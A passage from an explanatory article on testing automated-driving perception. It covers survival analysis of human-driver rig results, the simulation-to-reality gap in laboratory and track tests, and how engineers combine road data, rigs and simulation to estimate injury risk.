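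The remaining gap also reflects the difference between simulated towns and Californian roads. A follow-up paper, *survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023), uses a new road figure of 775,335 kilometres, based only on accidents directly linked to the automated car's behaviour. This raises the factor to about 230,000, because the rig's figure is still 3.34 kilometres.

### Drives that end without a failure

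Another problem with the second campaign's averages is that the one for the original network makes it look worse than it was. The network had 13 corner cases in 121 kilometres, or one every 9.3 kilometres, but the paper gives an average of 7.73. Thirteen times 7.73 is only 100 kilometres, so the average apparently leaves out about 21 kilometres of driving that didn't end in a corner case.

Survival analysis avoids this error. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. In the follow-up, a drive ended after 600 seconds if no corner case had occurred, so the researchers knew only that the time to a corner case was longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

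The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses censored drives for as long as they last. At each time when a corner case occurs, it multiplies the previous estimate by

(*n* − *d*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of drives still running just before that time and *d* is the number that then end in a corner case. Here is an invented example with five drives:

| Time | Drives still running | What happens | Estimated share without a corner case |
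|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 5 | One corner case | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 200 seconds | 4 | The safety driver intervenes out of boredom | 0.80 |
| 300 seconds | 3 | One corner case | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 600 seconds | 2 | Both drives reach the time limit | 0.53 |

The drive that the driver ended out of boredom counts as still running at 100 seconds but not at 300. The five drives lasted 1,800 seconds in total and produced two corner cases, or one every 900 seconds. Averaging only the two failure times would wrongly suggest one every 200 seconds.

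Kowol and colleagues used this method to compare networks in different weather. They trained a baseline network on clear daytime images only. They then retrained it separately on rain, fog and night to make three specialist networks, and on all three conditions together to make a universal one. The drivers spent 120 minutes on each combination in the table, for a total of 160 drives and 48 corner cases:

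| Network | Clear | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| Universal | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Specialist for that condition | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the baseline network, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 63 percent after 300 seconds and 43 percent after 600. So about 37 percent of its drives failed in the first five minutes, and about a third of the rest failed in the next five.

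The rate at which drives still running fail at a given moment is called the hazard. A hazard ratio compares this rate between two conditions, so a ratio of 2 means that failures occur twice as fast. Kowol and colleagues estimated these ratios with a Cox model, which calculates the effects of weather and network together and assumes that each ratio stays the same throughout a drive:

| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
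|---|---|---|
| Night instead of day | 5.83 | 2.23 to 15.22 |
| Rain, per point on the simulator's scale | 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.02 |
| Fog, per point on the simulator's scale | 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |
| Universal instead of baseline network | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Specialist instead of baseline network | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.17 |

The ratios for rain and fog are each for a single point on a scale from 0 to 100, so they look small beside the ratio for night. Over 100 points, a ratio of 1.01 compounds to 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7. Even so, the evidence for either effect falls short of the usual 95 percent confidence. The model also assumes that fog affects every network equally, including those trained on fog, which may hide its effect on the others. The baseline network alone had 13 corner cases in fog and 4 in clear weather, a ratio of 3.25, with an interval from 1.06 to 10 by the earlier formula. Its ratio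 for rain is 1.25, with an interval from 0.34 to 4.7.

The universal network's improvement over the baseline is clear even in this small study. Kowol and colleagues also see a trend in favour of the specialists but warn that they have few data points. Across rain, fog and darkness, the specialists had one corner case in total and the universal network had seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7 percent of the time. Specialists also depend on the car choosing the right one. On clear images, the fog specialist's pedestrian IoU was only 0.07, compared with 0.45 for the universal network.

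### The drivers' part in the result

The rig separates perception from planning by replacing the planning software with a person who can already drive. If that person drives toward a pedestrian, the likely cause is the labelled image. The rig also shows which perception errors matter in a closed loop. In fog, the baseline network's pedestrian IoU was 0.024, meaning its pedestrian labels barely overlapped the actual pedestrians. Yet the safety driver intervened only about once every nine minutes, presumably because usually nobody was in the way.

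A human driver can also compensate for perception errors. The weak network sometimes showed small patches of "pedestrian" or "vehicle" where there was nothing. The semantic drivers at first braked suddenly for these patches, but learned to ignore them because earlier frames had shown nothing there. Planning software without that experience might keep braking, so tests on the rig can understate the harm from false detections. A driver who ignores small patches may also ignore a real pedestrian in the distance, and the resulting corner case is then partly caused by the driver's habit.

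A later experiment by one of the two drivers shows that such adaptation can strongly affect results. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained programs to follow other vehicles along a straight road in CARLA and hid some of those vehicles from the programs. A program trained with a correct view always crashed when the vehicle directly ahead was invisible. One trained with vehicles that kept disappearing drove more slowly, braked more and kept a greater distance. It still failed when a vehicle ahead was invisible, but sometimes because it waited until time ran out, not because it crashed. The same perception error can therefore cause different numbers of collisions, depending on what the driver has learned to expect.

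The people on the Wuppertal rig could adapt in the same way. They didn't know how each network had been trained, but the semantic driver could see how good the network's image was and slow down when it was poor. In the second campaign, the drivers averaged 19.6 km/h with the network trained on extra pedestrians, 17.7 with the original one and 17.4 with the one trained on corner cases. The slowest drives had the fewest corner cases per kilometre and the fastest had the most. Traffic or the drivers' confidence in the image may explain the difference in speed.

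Having two people swap seats doesn't separate the driver's skill from the supervisor's readiness to intervene. Suppose there are more interventions when Anna drives and Ben supervises than when they swap. Anna may be worse at reading the labelled image, or Ben may intervene sooner, and more hours with the same pair won't show which. Separating the two effects would take several drivers, each paired with several supervisors. To learn whether one network is better for people in general, each pair would also have to drive with every network.

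Kowol suggests repeating the experiment in a real driving-school car. The semantic driver would see the network's output through virtual-reality glasses, and the instructor would have a second set of controls. The first drives would be at low speed in a closed area.

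## Checking laboratory results against real driving

A rig's results are useful only if the same perception system would behave similarly with real objects in real light. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's results in a virtual or laboratory test and its results in the matching real test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A false alarm is a laboratory failure that doesn't occur in reality, so engineers may spend weeks on a problem caused by the rig. False confidence occurs when a system passes in the laboratory but would fail in real driving.

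Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies of the gap between laboratory tests and real driving. In 76 percent of the studies, researchers tried to reduce the gap, mainly by making scenes, road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies combined different kinds of measurement, such as how well the sensor data match and how the car behaves. Realistic content alone doesn't prove that a laboratory test and a real one would give the same result, so engineers have to compare the results directly.

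### Matched runs on a track and in a laboratory

Engineers compare laboratory and track results by staging a scene on a proving ground, recording where everything is, and reproducing the scene on the rig with the same sensors. Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues (2023) published recordings of this kind from Ingolstadt in *TWICE Dataset*. They put a camera, a radar and a lidar on a small electric car and recorded eight scenarios on an outdoor track, including a cyclist ahead of the car, a braking car and a pedestrian walking away. The conditions were daylight, night, artificial rain and snow.

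In the laboratory, the CarMaker simulator reproduced the same scenarios for the camera and radar. The camera received the images in two ways, by filming a display and through direct data injection.

The dataset contains 135 track runs and 154 laboratory runs. The 19 extra laboratory runs come from the cyclist scenario. A car had to tow the dummy cyclist on the track, and the researchers reproduced each of these runs in the laboratory both with and without the towing car. Comparing the two versions shows whether the towing car, which wouldn't be there on a real road, affects detection.

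Even matched runs can have errors in the ground truth. The satellite receivers on some targets occasionally lost signal, and the researchers interpolated the missing positions. They also checked the positions against boxes drawn by the detection network YOLOv4 and corrected them where necessary, which can introduce the detector's own errors into the ground truth.

### Measuring ordinary variation first

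Two runs of the same scene on the same track rarely give identical results. Suppose a camera first detects a pedestrian dummy at 41, 42, 44, 46 and 47 metres in five track runs, and at 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 metres in five rig runs. The averages are 44 and 40 metres, a gap of 4 metres. With only one run in each place, an engineer might have found no gap (41 and 41) or a gap of 8 metres (47 and 39).

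To find out how far chance could explain the 4-metre difference, engineers calculate its standard error from the variance of each set, a measure of its spread. The variances here are 6.5 and 0.5, so the standard error is

√(6.5 / 5 + 0.5 / 5) = 1.2 metres.

With only five runs, the 95 percent margin is about 2.6 times the standard error, or 3 metres, so the true gap is probably between 1 and 7 metres. The rig differs from the track, but estimating the gap precisely would take more runs.

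The results also vary less on the rig than on the track, so the rig won't reproduce the occasional run in which the camera reacts unusually late.

Most combinations of scenario and weather in the Ingolstadt dataset have between three and seven track runs, enough for a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The pedestrian scenario in snow has only one run, so engineers cannot tell whether a laboratory result that differs from it is outside the normal variation. Simulators can also give different results for identical inputs, so engineers have to repeat simulated runs too.

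### False alarms and missed failures

Once engineers know the ordinary variation, they can compare verdicts scene by scene. In this invented example, they run 200 pedestrian scenes both on the rig and on a track:

| | Network misses the pedestrian on the track | Network detects the pedestrian on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misses on the rig** | 24 | 36 (false alarms) | 60 |
| **Detects on the rig** | 6 (missed failures) | 134 | 140 |
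| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The rig and the track agree in 158 scenes, or 79 percent. Of the 60 rig failures, 36 (60 percent) are false alarms that don't recur on the track. The rig misses 6 of the 30 track failures, or 20 percent.

To find failures that the rig missed, engineers have to repeat on the track some of the scenes that the network passed on the rig. Track time is expensive, and repeating only the 60 scenes that failed on the rig would save some of it. That would confirm 24 failures and dismiss 36, but engineers would learn nothing about the other 140 scenes. If they also repeat 60 of those 140, picked at random, they have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of the six in which the rig missed a real failure.

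Average failure rates don't reveal the six missed failures either. The network misses 30 percent of pedestrians on the rig and 15 percent on the track, so the rig overstates the failure rate by 15 percentage points. This gap equals the number of false alarms minus the number of missed failures, divided by the number of scenes: (36 − 6) / 200 = 0.15. A rig can therefore overstate the failure rate and still miss real failures. If there were as many missed failures as false alarms, the gap would be zero however often the rig and track results disagreed.

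As with robustness scores, an overall figure can hide one dangerous condition, so engineers need a separate table for each.

Some disagreement between laboratory and track results is due to chance. If a network detects a certain pedestrian in half of all runs, two runs on the same track will disagree half the time. Engineers can allow for this by running some scenes twice on the track and using the disagreement between those runs as a baseline.

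### A Mobileye 630 on a track and on a bench

Engineers compared laboratory and track tests of the Mobileye 630, an aftermarket driver-assistance camera. In the laboratory, they mounted it on a bench in front of either GoPro recordings of real scenes or scenes simulated in Prescan. The results from the simulated scenes agreed better with the track results than those from the recordings did, although the recordings showed real objects and lighting.

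One plausible reason is that a recorded scene passes through two cameras. The GoPro's lens, exposure and compression alter the scene before the Mobileye films it, whereas a simulator can render the scene for the Mobileye's position and field of view. An error in the recording's scale, like a misplaced screen, also distorts the distances that the Mobileye estimates from apparent size.

The camera detected objects and warned of collisions at shorter distances on the bench than on the track. At 50 km/h, a camera that reacts 7 metres later leaves half a second less for braking. A bench test with a fixed minimum distance could therefore fail a camera that would pass on the track.

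A fixed correction for the shortfall would be wrong in individual runs, because the camera's response also varied when it was shown the same images again. Comparing bench results with a range of normal track results, as in the Mobileye 6 screening study, at least accounts for the variation in the track results.

### Day, night, fog and rain

The gap can also differ between weather conditions. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*. They built a scene on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They then ran the same production object detector on all the videos and compared its real and simulated scores for each condition. Using two simulators helps show whether a gap is specific to one of them.

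Reway, Drechsler and colleagues used a similar method to test a network that marks where a car can drive (*Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*). In an indoor hall, they placed a dummy cyclist in front of a stationary car, with a dummy car in the oncoming lane. They set the lighting to 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and produced fog with a visibility of 20 metres. They then rebuilt the scene in CarMaker with a virtual camera in the same position.

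They calculated two scores. The first is the share of truly free pixels that the network marks as free, and the second is the share of occupied pixels that it marks as occupied. The table shows how far the real and simulated scores differed:

| Score | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels marked correctly | 5.9 percent | 8.6 percent | 335 percent |
| Occupied pixels marked correctly | 4.1 percent | 3.7 percent | 0.6 percent |

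In fog, the network marked very little of the road as free in both the hall and the simulator. A network that marks everything as occupied gets every occupied pixel right, so the second score is close to perfect in both places and can't be used to tell them apart. This is why fog seems to be the best-simulated condition when judged by that score alone.

The 335 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Reway and colleagues write that they used the real result as the reference, and that the network found no free space in some simulated fog images. But a score can't fall by more than 100 percent of its reference, so either the simulated score was more than four times the real one, or the calculation used the simulated score as the reference. The simulated and real fog results clearly don't match, but the percentage alone doesn't show which was better.

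Reway and colleagues conclude that simulation can be sufficient for day and night but not for fog, because the simulator's fog model lacks the physical parameters that define real fog. Their example images give reason for more caution. By day, the network recognised the dummy cyclist in the hall but missed the simulated one, and it detected a nonexistent vehicle on the simulated kerb. It also missed the simulated cyclist at night. The scores still differed by less than 9 percent because a cyclist covers only a small part of the image. The day and night results therefore support using the simulator to measure how much free road the network finds, but not to test whether it detects cyclists.

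### A single number for the gap

Reway later introduced G, a measure that combines established perception scores into one number for the gap between a real test drive and its laboratory counterpart. A positive G means that the laboratory test underestimates how well perception does on the proving ground. G probably comes from Reway's doctoral dissertation on the simulation-to-reality gap in perception tests, which TH Ingolstadt's *Congratulations on your doctorate* lists by title.

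Reway compared drives by day, at night and in rain, using more than two hours of recordings that appear to be the Ingolstadt dataset. G was mostly positive. The gap was consistently smaller when the real camera filmed the simulated scene on a display and the real radar received artificial echoes than when the rig injected data directly.

The display gave results closer to those from the track than the injected images did, even though the injected images had no distortion and the display distorted the picture so much that the researchers had to recalibrate the camera. A likely reason is that a real sensor adds noise and other imperfections like those in the network's training images. The result is useful evidence for keeping the real lens and sensor in the test.

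Reway concludes that daytime tests can justifiably move to the laboratory. Tests in bad weather still need real drives until developers have better models of how weather disturbs the sensors. Reway intends G to help manufacturers show regulators how faithful a simulation is, and a single number per condition is convenient for that. But the laboratory can still miss failures when G is mostly positive, just as the pessimistic rig in the invented example missed six, so regulators would also need the scene-by-scene verdicts.

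Testers who only want to rank conditions by difficulty can accept a less faithful rig. If pedestrians are always detected 5 metres too late in the rig, the results still show correctly that heavy rain is worse than light rain. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues examined whether simulated images reproduce such trends. They ran two versions of a vehicle detector on real road scenes and on simulations of the same scenes, including a Dutch intersection in dry and rainy weather, by day and at night.

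Fokkinga and colleagues found that simulation can approximate real performance, but that it is still hard to judge a simulation without a large set of labelled real images. Even the trends in simulated results can mislead. In an earlier comparison they cite, bad conditions lowered detection scores in similar ways in a large set of real driving images and a large simulated set. But detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the simulated ones.

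### Errors in both directions on a small car

Reway's laboratory was mostly pessimistic, but other set-ups can be optimistic. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found errors in both directions with a single simulator. They built a virtual copy of a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, and compared four kinds of test:

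| Test | What the sensors deliver | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Simulated data | Simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated data | Real car |
| Mixed reality | Real data with virtual obstacles added | Real car |
| Real | Real data | Real car |

In the two hybrid tests, a motion-capture system measured the real car's position 100 times a second so that the simulator could show the scene from the same place.

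The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, which they had trained on real images from one room. The other was a conventional program that found obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. Both had to stay in their lane and avoid obstacles. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road:

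| System and scene | Real | Software | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor program, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

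The software test gave false alarms for the camera network in the difficult scene. The network had been trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked very different. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, images with simulated obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

In the unfamiliar room, the same network completed every run in the simulator, but the real car left the road every time. The real camera filmed a background that the network had never seen, and the simulator probably didn't reproduce what was unfamiliar about the room. An engineer who had adjusted the simulator's results upward because of the first comparison would have overestimated the car's real performance even more here.

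The software test also overstated how well the depth-sensor program worked. The real car failed in four of eight runs, while the simulated car completed all eight. The researchers then bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. Both cars completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception. They did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean, so the simulator also understated how much real results vary from run to run.

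Using a real car with simulated sensor data corrected most errors in the car's movement, such as a simulated left turn that was 45 percent too tight. It didn't help the camera network, which still failed every run in the difficult scene. With the depth-sensor program, it reproduced some of the real failures, but one happened at a different obstacle. Mixed reality reproduced the real number of failures in every scene, and its collisions happened in the same place as the real ones.

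These numbers are small. If the camera network were equally likely to fail in the software test and in reality, a split as uneven as five failures against none would occur less than 1 percent of the time. For the depth-sensor program's four failures against none, the figure is about 8 percent, so that comparison would be weak without the test that bypassed perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the model car, the simple indoor tracks and the simulator's limited realism may also have enlarged the gap. They expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to show similar problems, but to a different degree.

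A laboratory test can overstate or understate perception failures, depending on what the set-up changes. Unfamiliar rendering, a blurred display or an exaggerated fog model makes the network's task harder and produces failures that would not occur on the road. Noise-free sensor data, empty backgrounds and missing effects such as glare make the task easier and hide real failures. The same rig can do both. For example, a monitor may blur a distant pedestrian and also be too dim to dazzle the camera, so the test overstates failures on small figures and understates those caused by low sun. Engineers therefore can't use one correction for all conditions.

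### The right output for the wrong reason

Even when the real and laboratory results agree, the network may have reached them for different reasons. *Quantifying and Bridging the Fidelity Gap* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that steers 20 degrees left because a dog is ahead. In the simulated version, the network overlooks the dog but steers left by the same amount because of a nearby traffic sign. Comparing only the outputs would show perfect agreement, and engineers would wrongly conclude that the simulator is suitable for testing whether the car avoids dogs.

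To detect such cases, Safaei and colleagues compare which parts of the real and simulated images determine the network's output. For each image, a program searches for the smallest set of pixels whose replacement changes the output. It repeats the search with different random starting points and averages the results into a map of 16 by 16 squares, in which high values mark decisive areas. It then calculates the mean squared difference between the maps of the real and simulated images.

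With only four squares, the map for the real image might be (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first square contains the dog. The map for the simulated image might be (0, 1, 0, 0), where the second square contains the sign. The difference is (1² + 1² + 0² + 0²) / 4 = 0.5. If the network had relied on the dog in both images, the difference would be 0. A pair of images passes if the difference is below a chosen threshold, and the pass rate is the share of pairs that pass.

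Safaei and colleagues applied the measure to 2,126 pairs of real KITTI images and simulated copies for steering, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. In one pair, they adjusted the image generator to make the network's outputs for the drivable area agree better. This reduced the disagreement between outputs by 74 percent but increased the difference between maps by 16 percent. Across the pairs set aside for testing, agreement between outputs was only weakly related to agreement between maps, with rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.13.

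The clearest example comes from a single pair of images, but the weak correlations support the view that matching outputs are poor evidence that the system reached them for the same reasons. The pass rate is harder to interpret because, in their experiments, Safaei and colleagues set the thresholds so that 90 or 95 percent of the simulated images in a calibration set would pass. A high pass rate therefore shows only that new images are about as good as those. They also mention deriving thresholds from matched pairs of real images, which would be more informative because it would show whether a simulated image differs from a real one by more than two real images differ from each other.

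The measure also takes a lot of computing and depends on how reliably the search finds the decisive pixels. So far it covers only single camera images, not closed-loop driving. A simpler check is to remove the suspected cue from both the simulation and the track. If the network still steers left after engineers remove the dog from the simulated scene, but not after they remove the dummy dog from the track, its matching outputs had different causes.

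### Which conditions can move to the laboratory

Agreement in one condition or task doesn't guarantee agreement in another, so engineers have to decide separately for each combination, such as detecting cyclists at night. They can move it to the laboratory if matched runs meet these requirements:

- The failure rates on the rig and the track differ by no more than a margin that the engineers set beforehand, after allowing for ordinary variation.
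- When engineers repeat a random sample of rig passes on the track, they find no more failures than they can accept.
- Changing the suspected cause of a failure, such as the colour of a jacket, has the same effect in both places.

The second requirement determines most of the cost. If 60 randomly chosen tests that passed on the rig also pass on the track, the 3 / *n* rule for runs without a failure gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on the share of rig passes that hide a failure. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 track runs without a failure.

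By this rule, ordinary daylight scenes are the best candidates, although the missed cyclist shows that even these need checking for each type of road user. Night scenes may qualify for some tasks, such as finding free road. Simulated fog, rain and snow don't yet qualify. Engineers can still use them to search for weaknesses, but they have to confirm any failures in real weather and can't treat a pass as evidence of safety.

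Approval for a condition also lapses when the rig or the network changes. A new camera, display or simulator version can change the gap between laboratory and road results, and a retrained network may rely on different cues even if the rig stays the same. After such a change, engineers have to repeat at least a random sample of the matched runs, including some that the previous version passed.

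## Dividing the work between laboratory and road

Once engineers have approved a rig for a condition, they can use it to estimate how often perception fails in that condition. To judge whether a car is safe enough, they also need to know how often cars meet the condition, how often a failure injures someone, and how much risk comes from conditions that nobody has listed. These numbers have different best sources:

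| What engineers need to know | Best source |
|---|---|
| How often cars meet each condition | Recordings of ordinary driving |
| How often perception fails in that condition | Laboratory rig |
| Whether the rig's results hold with real objects and light | Test track |
| How often a failure injures someone | Accident statistics and crash simulations |
| Which conditions are missing from the list | Public roads |

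### Adding up the risk

Engineers can combine these numbers in one formula:

risk = sum over all listed conditions of (exposure × failure probability × probability of harm) + risk from unseen conditions.

Exposure is the number of times a car meets a condition per kilometre or per hour. Here is an invented example with two conditions:

| | Reflective clothing at night | Yellow jacket in heavy rain |
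|---|---|---|
| Encounters in 200,000 km of road recordings | 100 | 4 |
| Exposure per million km | 500 | 20 |
| Misses in 3,000 rig cases | 60 | 1,200 |
| Failure probability | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Probability that a miss injures someone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Injuries per million km | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Standard error | 0.016 | 0.040 |

The two conditions together cause 0.18 injuries per million kilometres, with a standard error of 0.043. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the four encounters with yellow jackets. A count of four has a standard error of √4 = 2, or 50 percent, while the failure probability from the rig is accurate to about 2 percent. Running four times as many cases on the rig would reduce the standard error of the total only from 0.043 to 0.042, while collecting four times as much road data would reduce it to 0.024.

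The example treats the probability of harm as known. If it is really 0.02, the risk doubles, however carefully the engineers measured the other quantities.

The term for unseen conditions can be just as important. Suppose two other kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in the 200,000 kilometres. Unseen kinds of failure then occur about 10 times per million kilometres, by the Good–Turing estimate. With the same probability of harm, they add another 0.10 injuries, with a standard error of 0.07. The rig can't reduce this uncertainty, because nobody knows which conditions to reproduce on it.

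De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, made a similar calculation with real traffic data. They took 63 hours of recordings from a car that 20 people drove along a fixed route, and extracted three types of scenario. They then simulated a simple adaptive cruise control in 10,000 variations of each type. The last two columns show how uncertain the crash probability is for each of two reasons:

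| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Crash probability | Uncertainty from limited recordings | Uncertainty from limited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 |

More simulation would have helped very little here, because the estimate of how often the vehicle ahead brakes gently or violently comes from the recordings, and most crashes happen in the rare violent cases. About 37 hours into the recordings, the car was travelling at 100 km/h when it approached a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h. That one encounter visibly raised the estimated risk for encounters of its type.

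Engineers can likewise use a perception rig to measure how often a network misses people in light, moderate and heavy rain, but they need road data on how common each intensity is to calculate one failure probability for "rain". De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated a crude controller without sensor errors, so their crash rates are weak evidence of how often real cars would crash. Their uncertainty figures also don't cover missing scenario types, which they treat as a separate problem.

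### What the alternatives to road tests lack

If road data matter this much, engineers need to know how far other methods can reduce the driving. Betschinske and colleagues rated their ten approaches on four criteria:

- whether engineers can calculate how much driving the approach saves
- whether its assumptions could make the result invalid
- whether any data, proof or method needed to apply it is still missing
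- whether it works without access to the inside of the system.

Six of the approaches show why a full replacement is so hard to find:

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the trigger and the system's response separately | Each may be easier to measure than the failure itself | Response rates from an earlier system may not hold for the new one |
| Test redundant sensors separately | Each sensor needs less evidence | Sensors may share weaknesses |
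| Drive demanding routes | More hazards per kilometre | Nobody has shown how to convert the results to ordinary driving |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more common than failures | The answer depends heavily on how engineers measure "near" |
| Convert old recordings for new sensors | No new driving | No published method shows that the converted data match the new hardware |
| Test chosen scenarios | No waiting for them to occur | No accepted threshold for covering enough of them |

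Scenario-based testing is the approach closest to a laboratory rig, but it has problems beyond the missing threshold. A set of scenarios has no direct equivalent in kilometres, so engineers can't simply subtract it from the required distance. They also assume that nothing unexpected happens between the levels they test, which isn't always true. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every real-world influence, and even the evidence that a set of scenarios covers enough has to come from driving data. They therefore expect testing to still depend partly on road tests even if researchers solve the other problems.

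This is a strong argument for road testing, and it doesn't obviously serve its funder's interests. The supplier Continental funded the review, and two of its employees co-wrote it, but a supplier would save a great deal of money if it could do without test drives. However, the review doesn't show that driving alone is enough, since it set out to shorten test distances that are impractical for highly automated cars. It finds particular promise in separating triggers from responses and in studying near misses, because both also teach engineers how the system behaves.

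### When driving finds more than chosen scenarios

Testers also use road driving and chosen scenarios to find faults, and neither is always better. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show this with a model borrowed from software testing. They define the failure probability per scenario as the chance that a car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its real operation. It is the sum of the failure probabilities for each type of scenario, each weighted by that type's share of traffic.

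Suppose a car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a share *q* of all real scenarios. Engineers repair the fault completely as soon as they see it. After *t* random scenarios on the road, the expected failure probability is

*q* × (1 − *q*)ᵗ.

Now suppose they instead divide the *t* tests equally among *n* types of scenario, and the fault affects only one type, where it causes a failure in a share *d* of cases. The expected failure probability is then

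*q* × (1 − *d*)^(*t* / *n*).

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 tests and 100 types of scenario, with a fault that causes a failure in 0.5 percent of cases of one type:

| Share of that type in real traffic | Chance of finding the fault on the road | Chance of finding it with 100 tests per type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 39 percent |
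| 10 percent | 99 percent | 39 percent |

Chosen scenarios do better than driving only if the affected type makes up less than 1 / *n* of traffic, so driving is best at finding the faults that cause the most failures. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM programs in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could repair hundreds of such faults without making the product much safer.

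If the fault can occur in any type of scenario, as a general weakness of perception might, testing chosen scenarios is better than driving in ordinary traffic only if those scenarios provoke the fault more often. A guided search on a rig is meant to find such scenarios.

The model compares equal numbers of tests, which favours the road. A rig can run 5,760 cases a day, while a car may drive for hours without meeting a relevant scenario, so in practice the laboratory will often be the better choice even for fairly common types. But if the rig doesn't reproduce the fault or nobody has listed the type, the chance *d* is zero and no number of laboratory tests will reveal the fault. The model also assumes that every repair works and creates no new faults.

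### How BMW combined track, fleet and simulation

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed the system. The paper's figures are examples chosen to illustrate the method clearly, not measurements of the real car.

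The engineers begin by requiring the automated system to injure people less often than human drivers do in the same kind of traffic, with a safety margin. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, which gives a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then list hazardous scenarios, such as a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and estimate the risk of each.

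On a test track, engineers test which factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the target vehicle. In the example, they vary the vehicle's sideways position and angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. Testing a baseline and one change to each of these four factors, with 20 runs per condition, takes 100 runs. More elaborate designs also vary several factors together. The engineers store the raw sensor data with the ground truth so they can test each new software version on the same data without returning to the track.

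Customers' cars provide data on how often vehicles block a lane and at what positions and speeds. Their older sensors are good enough for this, but not for predicting how well the new sensors perform, so BMW also needs a development fleet with the new ones. Because rare scenarios hardly occur in that fleet's data, the engineers re-enact them on the track, up to 1,000 times in the example, with positions and speeds drawn at random from the customer data.

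Finally, a simulation combines these measurements. It draws each sensor's detection distance from the experimental results, so it doesn't have to render realistic images. It then calculates when the car brakes, whether and how fast it hits the obstacle, and how likely a severe injury is. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave an average injury probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined.

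The simulation also showed that most of this risk came from driving fast past a queue in the next lane. The engineers capped the car's speed relative to traffic in that lane, which brought the risk within the limit. A long road test might have revealed the excessive risk only after injuries had occurred.

Redundant sensors reduce the amount of testing further. The car brakes if at least two of its three sensor types detect an obstacle. Suppose they miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. The engineers estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

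The saving depends on that independence. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. If one encounter in 10,000 contains something that makes two sensors fail at once, the failure probability is ten times the calculated value, and 1,000 encounters are too few to rule that out. The engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure and include them in the simulation.

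This is the most complete published example of dividing the work, but it covers only a car driving slowly on motorways. Werling, who works for BMW, and colleagues report that the system performs as expected in customers' hands, but they give no figures. They also accept that they may have overlooked a hazardous scenario. A team therefore monitors the customer fleet for unexpected clusters of emergency stops, and BMW can switch the system off on individual stretches of road.

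### School buses after a software update

After a software update, engineers have to repeat the tests that the old version failed and a sample of those it passed. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it is to confirm on the road that a fix works.

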